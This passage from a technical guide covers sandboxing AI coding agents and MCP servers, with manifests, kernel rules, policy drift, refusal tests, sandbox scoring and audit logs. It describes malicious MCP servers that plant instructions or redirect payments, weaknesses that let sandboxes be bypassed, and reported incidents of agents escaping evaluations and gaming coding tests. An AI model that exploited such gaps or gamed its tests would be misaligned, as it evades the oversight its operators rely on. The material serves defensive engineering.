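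1. The file server's manifest requests reading and writing, and the web server's requests outgoing connections.
2. On the first run, the user approves read access to the code directory and write access to the README file. For the web server, the user enters the address it may contact.
3. The program starts each server in its own container with those permissions. If the agent tries to add one that the manifest doesn't cover, such as an environment variable, the program stops.
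4. On later runs, the user has to approve permissions that change often, such as file directories, again. A developer can put fixed ones in the manifest, such as the address of the only service a server ever contacts.

The container gets its files through mounts and its environment variables from a list. Restricting network access takes more steps. When the container starts, a script installs the MCP server from a public package registry, looks up the IP addresses of the approved hosts, and sets the firewall to allow those addresses and block all other traffic.

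The firewall rules allow more than the user approved. The user approves a web address, such as a documentation page, but the firewall filters by IP address, so it also permits every other page on that site and any other site that shares the IP address. The script also installs the package before the firewall rules take effect. Installing a package can run its code, and Docker attaches files and environment variables when it creates the container, so a malicious package might read them while the network is still open. An operator can avoid this by installing the server in advance, in a container that holds no private data.

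*Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) recommends similar containers for all MCP servers, with read-only files by default and no credentials or environment variables from the host. It also recommends a gateway that removes personal data from replies and blocks secrets in requests. AgentBound has no such gateway and covers only MCP servers. Tests that the harness runs through its own shell tool would need a separate sandbox, such as the bubblewrap policy described earlier.

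### How accurate generated manifests are

Few MCP servers have a manifest, so Bühler and colleagues used language models to write them. One model read a server's code and documentation five times and drafted a manifest each time, and a second model combined the drafts. They generated manifests for 296 popular servers. This cost $99.25 in total, including a second version that used Android's own permissions. About 83% of the servers needed outgoing connections, 80% read environment variables, 74% read files and 49% wrote them.

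The researchers then sent manifests to the developers of 96 servers. Developers accepted 17 as correct, rejected 4 and were still discussing 4. The other 71 didn't reply. The paper's abstract gives an accuracy of 80.9%, which is 17 of the 21 manifests accepted or rejected. The accepted manifests are 17.7% of all those sent. Most of the missing replies are probably due to busy or inactive projects, but the developers who replied may also have been unusually interested in the idea. They reviewed only the general permissions, not the specific files and addresses that determine what a server can reach.

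Two of the researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers, with 17 possible permissions per server, or 816 entries. The generated manifests matched 787 of these entries (96.4%). The comparison used one permission fewer than the published vocabulary, perhaps because an implementation may treat writing and deleting as a single permission.

That percentage is misleadingly high because most servers need only a few permissions. In the larger set, the four most common permissions together average about 2.9 per server. An empty manifest would therefore match a person's on roughly four-fifths of the entries, since both would omit the same permissions.

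In 23 of the 29 mistakes, the generated manifest omitted a permission that the handwritten one included, and in the other 6 it added one. The unnecessary permissions are harder to notice. The paper also reports a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.96, but these don't fit the pooled counts. If 6 additions give a precision of 0.94, the manifests contained about 94 correct permissions, and missing another 23 would put recall near 0.80. The researchers may have averaged the scores differently.

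### Which attacks the container stopped

Bühler and colleagues wrote a server designed to steal a private login key. Without a sandbox, it sent the key out. With the network blocked, it could read the key but not send it. When file limits were added, it couldn't read the key either.

In a test on 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections, AgentBound blocked the attacks in eight, stopped part of the attack in one, and did not stop those in the other five.

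| Type of server | Number | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map and weather servers whose code switches to another address | 2 | Blocked | The firewall permits only approved addresses |
| Servers with harmful instructions in a tool description | 2 | Blocked | The attack needed resources outside the permissions |
| Server that lets injected instructions read private files | 1 | Blocked | The files were outside the permissions |
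| Server that changes its description after gaining trust | 1 | Blocked | The new instructions needed files outside the permissions |
| Servers with harmful or faulty code | 2 | Blocked | The container limits files and shell commands |
| Server that combines several attacks | 1 | Partly blocked | Some parts need system resources, others only change the output |
| Time server whose description redirects payments made through another server | 1 | Not blocked | The payment goes through a permitted connection |
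| Chat server open to malicious database commands | 1 | Not blocked | The server needs the database |
| Servers that inject instructions into the model | 2 | Not blocked | The attack uses no system resources |
| Server with a flaw in its own logic | 1 | Not blocked | The flaw involves no system resources |

Bühler and colleagues use the term "semantic gap" for the five failures, which are the kind such a gap would produce. A gateway might have stopped the redirected payment with a rule restricting the recipient, and the server's developer could have prevented the malicious database commands by fixing the code.

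The success rate means little, because it depends on the mix of attacks in the two collections. The researchers also wrote the manifests for ten of the servers by hand during testing, so they could have chosen permissions that fitted the attacks. For the other four, they used manifests generated from the original, harmless versions, which is closer to real use. AgentBound blocked two of those four.

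### The cost in time

The container mainly adds time when a server starts. The paper gives start-up times with and without it, averaged over five runs on a MacBook and on a virtual machine running Debian Linux. These times exclude downloading and installing the server.

| Server | Added on macOS | Added on Debian |
|---|---|---|
| Key-stealing demonstration | 203 ms | 433 ms |
| Google Maps | 158 ms | 319 ms |
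| Weather | 89 ms | 236 ms |
| Time | 160 ms | 181 ms |
| WeChat | 321 ms | 276 ms |

Once a server was running, the container added an average of 0.6 milliseconds per operation on macOS and 0.29 on Debian. The operations were reading a file, writing a file, reading an environment variable and fetching a web page. An agent that starts its servers once and makes hundreds of calls would hardly be affected.

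The delay matters more if an operator starts a new container for every call. *Sandlock* (2026), which describes a lighter sandbox for agents' code, notes that one task may run commands dozens of times a minute, often enough for users to notice the container start-up delay. At the Debian average of 289 milliseconds, starting 30 containers would add almost nine seconds.

### New kernel rules for each call

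AgentBound sets permissions when a server starts, so they have to cover everything the server may do during the session. A file server that will edit one file now and another in an hour needs access to both from the beginning. *Sandlock* points out that the software running the agent usually has information that these fixed permissions don't reflect, including which tool the model has called, what happened in the previous step, and whether the task should start another process.

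AgentKernel's design would use such information to produce new kernel rules before each call, in two phases. The first phase examines the call. Fixed rules compare it with the agent's permissions, the tool's manifest, and limits on paths, commands and domains. If those rules can't settle an ambiguous or high-impact case, a language model judges whether the action fits the user's goal, and it may refer the decision to a person. This phase produces a list of the files, network destinations and name lookups that the tool may use. Zou and colleagues write it as:

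Allow(t) = SemanticEval(t, S_max, M_t, taint)

Here t is the tool call, S_max is the most the agent may ever do, M_t is the tool's manifest, and taint records whether the data behind the call came from an untrusted source.

In the second phase, a privileged program loads the list into the kernel before the tool starts. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that lets small programs run inside the kernel when chosen events occur. The same list applies to the tool's child processes. For example, if the maintenance agent asked to run only the billing tests, the kernel could give that run access to the billing directory and its dependencies and hide the rest of the repository.

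The design would suit test commands, because each one starts a new process that the privileged program can restrict before the command runs. It is harder to apply to an MCP server that stays running between calls. The privileged program would have to change the rules for a live process, and if the server handled two calls at once, the kernel could not easily match a request to open a file with the call that caused it.

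eBPF has limits too. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) explains that the kernel checks each program before loading it and rejects programs that are too complex or contain unbounded loops. A secret scan would therefore probably have to stay in the gateway. Some of the places where an eBPF program can attach also let it observe a system call but not block it. Zou and colleagues promise that no process can make a system call outside the list, but they also describe the program as pausing processes that violate the rules. If the pause comes after the system call, a file may already be gone, so an implementation has to use attachment points that can refuse a call beforehand. Linux is also the only major desktop system with full eBPF support, and the design would need something else on macOS and Windows.

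A more basic problem is that the kernel enforces whatever list the first phase produces. A test run may need libraries, settings and temporary files that the tool call doesn't mention. If the list omits them, the tests fail, but a list broad enough to include them may be no narrower than a fixed sandbox.

The evidence for AgentKernel is also much thinner than for AgentBound. The paper's stated contributions are a design, a security argument and a comparison with other systems based on the researchers' own ratings. They don't include experiments, and the researchers leave formal proofs to later work. Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) report the closest test of the general idea in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*. They found that software from Meta that can reapply kernel rules for each call blocked unlisted destinations but didn't stop a signed tool from misusing a permitted destination.

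### How the manifest and the sandbox drift apart

Even a correct translation can become wrong later. Chen and colleagues list "silent policy drift" as one way agent management can fail, and it can arise in the two layers in several ways.

Network addresses are the first thing to change, and AgentBound looks up each approved host's address only once, when the container starts. If the service moves to a new address, the sandboxed server loses its connection, and somebody may respond by allowing a wide range of addresses. A less visible problem is that another customer of the same hosting company may take over the old address, leaving the sandbox with permission to contact a host nobody approved. A proxy that checks the host name and looks up the address for every connection avoids both problems, which is why the maintenance agent uses one.

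The tool can also change after somebody approves it. AgentBound installs servers from a public registry at start-up, so unless the operator specifies an exact version, a restarted container may run different code under the same manifest. The container will still block new behaviour that needs extra resources, as it did with the server that changed its description, but it won't block new behaviour that stays within the old permissions. Installing the same copy each time solves this, but security fixes then wait for somebody to approve an update. Software can speed up approval by comparing the old and new manifests and sending the update to a person if the new version requests anything extra. The code still needs review, since an unchanged manifest doesn't prove that the code is harmless.

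Consent can become outdated, as when a flaw in Docker Sandboxes let an updated kit send an approved credential to a new destination. Docker normally fixes a container's mounts when it creates the container, so if a container lasts for a whole session, a user who withdraws access to a folder may have to restart the server. The interface should make clear when a change takes effect.

Some declarations are too broad from the start. One developer who reviewed an AgentBound manifest said the server should be able to read only the environment variables it uses, not all of them. Another pointed out that a server had permission to read files although it only contacted web services. AgentBound handles the first problem by asking the user about specific variables. But a user who is tired of approving directories one by one may select the whole home folder, and the container will then give the server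 access to all of it.

The tool's own files can help narrow the list. *My Credentials, Please* (2026) looks for MCP servers that let callers reach files outside their proper scope, which requires first working out what that scope is. A language model drafts a file policy from the server's launch settings, its description and the inputs that contain paths. The software then adds the libraries and system files that the source code requires, and runs a harmless call to see whether it still works. A successful call shows that the policy is wide enough for that call, but not that it is narrow enough. An operator can also compare the permissions with a few weeks of logs of what the server uses and remove any it never used. Asking the developer first is worthwhile, because a server may need some files only when it recovers from an error.

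People can also change one layer and forget the other. An engineer fixing a failed run might add a host to the proxy by hand and leave it there, or add a tool to the gateway without giving its server the files it needs. The missing files soon cause an error, but the leftover host doesn't. Generating both sets of rules from the manifest prevents this only if the generated files replace any manual changes, so the maintenance agent should rebuild its sandbox, proxy and gateway rules at the start of every run. The security package for Pi also checks at the start of each session that its sandbox is running. For the maintenance agent, that check should compare the sandbox's actual mounts and the proxy's loaded rules with the manifest, because a running sandbox can still have outdated permissions.

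## Testing that both layers hold

Comparing the maintenance agent's loaded rules with its manifest shows that the right rules are in place, but not that they work. A mount might cover the wrong path, or a proxy might block a host by name but accept its IP address. Apache Magpie, an open-source project that publishes isolation tools for coding agents, has a program that compares settings files with a baseline. According to its documentation, this check is static, and someone still has to verify enforcement on a running system. A tester therefore has to attempt the forbidden actions and confirm that they fail before approving a deployment.

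### GitLab's unprotected runs

GitLab calls an agent's job a flow. It can run flows inside Anthropic's sandbox program on a runner, a machine that carries out a project's automated jobs. According to GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox*, the container image must include that program, and the job must have the privileges to create user and mount namespaces. If either is missing, the flow still runs, but without the sandbox. The job log shows a warning, but the work itself may look normal.

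The lists of allowed and blocked domains also stop working, because only the sandbox enforces them. An administrator may see a strict list on the settings page while the flow can reach any destination the runner can.

By default, GitLab runs flows even when the sandbox is unavailable, so that they keep working. Since version 19.6, administrators and owners of top-level groups can turn on a setting called "Don't run flows when the sandbox is unavailable", which makes the job fail instead. Individual projects can't override it. But the check only looks for a command named `srt`, and a project with its own container image or setup script controls which program has that name. GitLab therefore warns that the setting can't guarantee isolation for those projects. A firewall on the runner's host still limits the flow's network access if the sandbox is missing.

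A tester who examines only the agent's own commands would miss the setup script, which runs outside the sandbox even when the sandbox works. GitLab's *Security considerations for flow execution* lists the credentials present at that stage, including an access token for the user who started the flow. Someone other than that user may have written the script.

### How to test a refusal

The tests need decoys so that a failure does no harm. For the maintenance agent, these are a fake login key in the home directory, a fake password in the repository's `.env` file, a server the company controls, and worthless issues on the tracker. The tester then tries each forbidden action.

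1. Try the action outside the sandbox, under the same user account. It should succeed. If the account can't read the decoy key there either, a refusal inside the sandbox proves nothing about the sandbox.
2. Try it inside the sandbox and record the exact error.
3. Find out which layer refused, using its log. The components further along should have no record of the request.
4. Bypass that layer and try again, to test the next one.

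A script should make these attempts, not the model. If a tester asks the model to delete an issue and the model declines, the request never reaches either layer. In SC Media, Karliner, who runs Pillar Security, distinguishes between a policy an agent should follow and a control that stops it.

Permitted work needs tests too, because a sandbox that blocks everything would pass every test that expects a refusal. The table gives the expected results for the maintenance agent. `OPS` is a decoy project, and the start-up program builds the sandboxes and connects the harness.

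| Attempt | Starting point | Expected result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start with bubblewrap missing, then with the proxy or gateway stopped | Start-up program | The run stops | The harness never calls the model |
| Change one character of the manifest | Start-up program | The run stops | Signature error in the start-up log |
| Print all environment variables | Fetch step and both sandboxes | No real credentials | A search for the real tokens finds nothing |
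| Read the decoy login key | Test sandbox | "No such file or directory" | The same account can read it outside |
| Read `/work/repo/.env` | Test sandbox | An empty file | The decoy password is visible outside |
| Change a source file | Test sandbox | "Read-only file system" | The file on the host is unchanged |
| Write 600 MB to `/tmp` | Test sandbox | An error at 512 MB | Size of the private filesystem |
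| Start 300 processes | Test sandbox | The kernel refuses beyond 256 | The control group's counter |
| Contact the decoy server by numerical address | Test sandbox | "Network is unreachable" | Nothing in the decoy server's log |
| Look up a unique name in a company domain | Both sandboxes | The lookup fails | No query reaches the domain's name server |
| Ask the proxy for the decoy server | MCP server's sandbox | The proxy refuses | Proxy log |
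| Create an issue in `OPS` | Tool call to the gateway | The gateway refuses | Gateway log names the `project` rule; no request at the proxy |
| Create an issue before any test has failed | Tool call to the gateway | The gateway refuses | Gateway log names the `requires` rule |
| Put the decoy password in a description | Tool call to the gateway | The gateway refuses | Gateway log names the secret scan |
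| Create six valid issues in one run | Tool calls to the gateway | Five succeed | The tracker shows five issues |
| Delete a decoy issue | Tool call to the gateway | The gateway refuses | Gateway log; no request at the proxy |
| Send the same deletion without using the gateway | MCP server's sandbox | The proxy refuses | Proxy log; no request at the tracker |
| Send the same deletion with the agent's real token | Outside both sandboxes | The tracker refuses | Tracker's log; the issue remains |
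| Create an issue after 31 minutes | Gateway, then the tracker directly | Both refuse | Gateway log; the tracker rejects the token |
| Run the agent with one failing test | Normal start | One accurate issue in `MAINT` | Matching records at the gateway, proxy and tracker |
| Run the agent with every test passing | Normal start | No issue | The test report matches a run outside the sandbox |

The table has three separate tests for deletion because testing only through the gateway would miss faults behind it. If the token could delete issues, the tester wouldn't find out, because the gateway would block the request first.

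The decoy password should be in a format the secret scan recognises. The person signing off should record as a known gap that the scan is weak at detecting ordinary-looking passwords.

### When to repeat the tests

Karliner advises repeating the relevant tests whenever models, tools, integrations or permissions materially change. For the maintenance agent, updates to the kernel, the sandbox program, the proxy and the tracker's interface should also prompt a retest. The tests are mostly short scripts, so an engineer can run the whole table after each change.

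Tests can go out of date when a sandbox changes. GitLab's sandbox once let flows write to their working directory and only one subdirectory of `/tmp`. Models kept using `/tmp` itself for temporary files, so *Allow /tmp writes in the SRT sandbox for Duo Workflow* proposed allowing writes to all of `/tmp` and moving the sandbox's settings file to a protected directory under `/opt`. GitLab's documentation now lists the file's location as a protected directory under `/var/tmp`. A test that tried to overwrite the settings file at its old path could keep passing even if nothing protected the new one.

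A tester also needs to know which version of the rules is active. GitLab reads a project's agent configuration only from the default branch, so a test run after editing the rules on another branch still uses the old rules.

Tests before deployment can't detect a fault that appears later. Raftari (2026), in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, compares evaluations at three AI companies in which agents reached real systems, and concludes that operators must verify a boundary while the agent is working. In some of those evaluations, the instructions described an offline simulation but the environment had a live internet connection. For the maintenance agent, a script in the test sandbox can check the boundary with little overhead by trying to read the decoy key and contact the decoy server at the start of each run and every few minutes afterward. If either attempt succeeds, the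 start-up program kills the run.

### What a clean result proves

Some tests measure how often something happens. Suppose a tester gives the agent 300 hostile test logs, and it never tries to put the decoy password in an issue. Let p be the chance of failure in one trial. If every trial is independent and has the same p, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

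(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 300 trials, the bound is about 1%. That may still be too high, because an agent that runs 50 times a day would fail every other day on average at that rate. Bounding the rate near 0.1% takes 3,000 trials.

The number of trials therefore matters as much as the absence of failures. The security company CrowdStrike states in *Secure Agent Harness Execution* that none of its offensive agents have escaped their sandboxes. That record would be compatible with an escape rate of up to about 10% if it covered 30 independent attempts, or up to about 0.1% if it covered 3,000.

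The formula assumes that future attempts resemble the trials, so it fails against an adversary who adapts. An attacker who meets a refusal tries something else and repeats whatever works. The agent may also find a route that no tester included. Anthropic has seen Claude models search a repository's git history for the answers to a coding test, and three hundred trials of other shortcuts would not have revealed that one. A new model also changes p, so testers have to start counting trials again.

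The gateway's check on the project name is deterministic, so 300 identical requests for `OPS` prove no more than one. For deterministic rules, the tester should instead check that the tests cover each rule, the values at its limits, and every route to the same effect. Tests of the project rule include `MAINT-PUBLIC`, `maint` in lower case, and a call with no project. Tests of the description include texts of 4,000 and 4,001 characters.

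CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, recommends tying each agent action to a principal (who is acting), an action, a resource and a condition. A tester can take a permitted call and change one of these at a time. For a valid `create_issue` call, the tester can change the principal to another agent, the action to `delete_issue`, the resource to the `OPS` project, or the condition to a run in which no test has failed. The gateway should refuse all four altered calls.

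Repeated trials are still useful where timing affects the outcome. For example, the Docker flaw in which a path could change between being checked and being used might appear in one run out of a thousand. But reviewing the code is more reliable than repeating the test, because an attacker can choose the timing.

A search of old logs that finds nothing is weak evidence that no incident occurred, unless the organisation can show that its records are complete and that the search would have recognised an incident. Raftari describes a review of 141,006 evaluation sessions in which Anthropic found three incidents. The company later found a fourth in sessions that the review had omitted. An organisation can test whether its search recognises incidents by planting a few harmless examples in the logs beforehand.

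### Scoring the sandbox

A tester may also want to compare the result with other sandboxes. *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, by georgebuilds, is an open scheme for this, and its first version covers 26 products. It scores the strength of each of seven sandbox layers: compute isolation, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control over actions, and logs.

- **0:** nothing enforces a limit.
- **1:** the process can ignore or bypass the limit. OpenAI's first network block on Windows would score 1.
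- **2:** separate software enforces the limit, and an operator can reconfigure it from outside.
- **3:** the kernel enforces the limit, and nobody can weaken it once it applies.
- **4:** the resource doesn't exist inside the sandbox, or hardware separates the two.

A second score, from 0 to 3, measures how detailed the control is, and tags list the systems each product runs on. The layer scores show where a product's protection is uneven. E2B, a service that runs agents in Firecracker microVMs, scores 4 for compute isolation but 1 for credentials, because the agent can read secrets in its environment variables. It has no score for control over actions. In georgebuilds' view, the most common setup is a strong virtual machine with an open network and real credentials inside, which gives a false sense of security.

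*Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, a guide to using the scheme, gives scores for common mechanisms. The table applies them to the maintenance agent, assuming both sandboxes load a seccomp filter. A dash means the sandbox doesn't address the layer.

| Layer | Tests | MCP server | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute isolation | 3 | 3 | Namespaces and a seccomp filter, on the host's kernel |
| Resource limits | 3 | 2 | Control groups limit the tests; the server has only a time limit and a small `/tmp` |
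| Files | 3 | 3 | Only the listed paths exist |
| Network | 3 | 2 | The tests have no network; an operator can change the proxy's rules |
| Credentials | 3 | 4 | Mounts hide secrets from the tests; the proxy keeps the token away from the server |
| Control over actions | – | 2 | The gateway checks each tool call |
| Logs | 1 | 2 | The harness logs each test command but not the files it opens; the gateway and proxy log every request |

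A sandbox without a network would normally score 4 on the network layer. This one scores 3 because the guide doesn't let a layer score higher than the compute isolation it depends on, and a test that took over the host's kernel could reach the network. The 4 for the server's credentials is generous for the same reason. The guide treats an external proxy as independent of the sandbox, but this proxy runs on the same machine and shares its kernel.

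Scoring the two sandboxes separately shows that the manifest sets no memory, processor or process limits for the MCP server. A faulty server could slow down the whole machine, so the `resources` block should set these limits. The scheme combines products by taking the highest score at each layer, which makes sense for two products around the same process but would hide the missing limits if applied to these two sandboxes.

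The scheme can also overstate protection against leaks. It counts data theft as addressed when the file, network and credential layers all score at least 2. The MCP server's sandbox meets that threshold, but the agent can still copy a password into an issue if the secret scan misses it. The scores don't reflect this leak because they measure how hard a limit is to bypass, and the leak doesn't bypass any limit.

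If a protection is off by default, the guide scores the product with it on and adds a note. But a GitLab flow would still have no protection if its sandbox failed to start, whatever the product's score. Most published scores also rest on documentation rather than testing, according to TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder. He adds that the scheme has no layer for what happens after containment fails, such as shutting down the agent or replacing its credentials, and that the score for logs doesn't reflect how quickly a warning reaches a person.

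The project includes a program, `ast-probe`, that runs inside a sandbox and scores all seven layers. It would be useful for detecting changes in the maintenance agent's test sandbox. But it can't read logs kept outside the sandbox, and it scores control over actions by checking whether protected system paths are writable, so it can't replace the tool-call tests in the table above.

### What OWASP and NIST documents add

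OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, has a Top 10 list of risks for AI agents and an *Agent Security Cheat Sheet*. Both describe threats and countermeasures in general terms. TechRadar calls them useful checklists that don't produce a comparable score. A tester can check which row of the test table covers each threat in them. A threat without a row needs either a new test or a written reason for leaving it out.

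Guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers the whole organisation. Raftari explains that organisations using its AI Risk Management Framework should govern, map, measure and manage risks continuously, not once before launch. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 has six functions, and the refusal tests mostly concern one of them, protect. For the maintenance agent, the other five call for a named person who approves the manifest (govern), an inventory of the agent's permissions (identify), alerts (detect), a way to stop the agent (respond) and a backup of the tracker (recover).

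Raftari argues that highly capable agents need more specific rules than these frameworks provide, for example on the scope of a task and on channels between agents. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation may provide more specific guidance. According to GitLab (2026), which sells software to government agencies, the center launched a programme in February on how agents should prove their identity, receive permissions and keep audit logs.

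### Logs for permitted actions

A log of refusals omits misuse of actions that the rules allow. In AgentBound's tests, for example, a malicious server redirected a payment through a permitted connection. Similarly, if the maintenance agent writes a disguised password in an issue, every component records a success. The operator therefore needs enough detail about successful calls to recognise misuse, and all records from a run need the same run number so that an investigator can link them.

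| Log | What it should record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Model version, instructions, tool results and proposed calls | The text that may have led to a call |
| Gateway | Every call, its arguments, the rule applied and the manifest version | Unusual or repeated issues |
| Proxy | Every request, its size and the credential used | Requests that no approved call explains |
| Tracker | Every change, with the account and token responsible | What actually happened |
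| Settings | Every change to a rule, and who made it | A permission that grew before the misuse |

GitLab's products already record much of this. *AI Governance* describes a session record that includes the developer's prompt, the tools and MCP servers the agent used, the model and the project. An investigator can download a copy that nobody can alter, or send the events to a security monitoring system. GitLab also logs when somebody creates or changes a rule about which tools an agent may use.

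Comparing two logs often reveals more than reading one. Every issue the tracker records under the agent's token should match one approved call at the gateway. An extra issue means something reached the tracker by another route, or the MCP server did more than the approved call specified. This comparison also works for an agent in a virtual machine, where the host's monitoring software can't monitor individual programs.

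The content of issues also needs checking. A program can search the tracker each day for the decoy password, including versions with spaces or in common encodings. It can also flag descriptions much longer than usual and issues about tests that passed. A person should read a sample of the rest, because a leak in ordinary sentences may not trigger any alert.

These logs can themselves leak data, because the harness records whatever the tests print. The operator should keep them where the agent can't reach them, limit access to the people who investigate incidents, and delete them after a fixed period.

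Somebody also has to act on alerts. In the OpenAI case, monitoring detected port scanning about two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but the evaluation continued. Karliner recommends naming a person to respond to alerts, and checking that the team can revoke credentials and stop the agent's processes. For the maintenance agent, a tester can plant the decoy password in an issue without warning, time how long somebody takes to respond, and then revoke the token during a run. The next request to the tracker should fail immediately, even if the proxy has a cached copy of the token.
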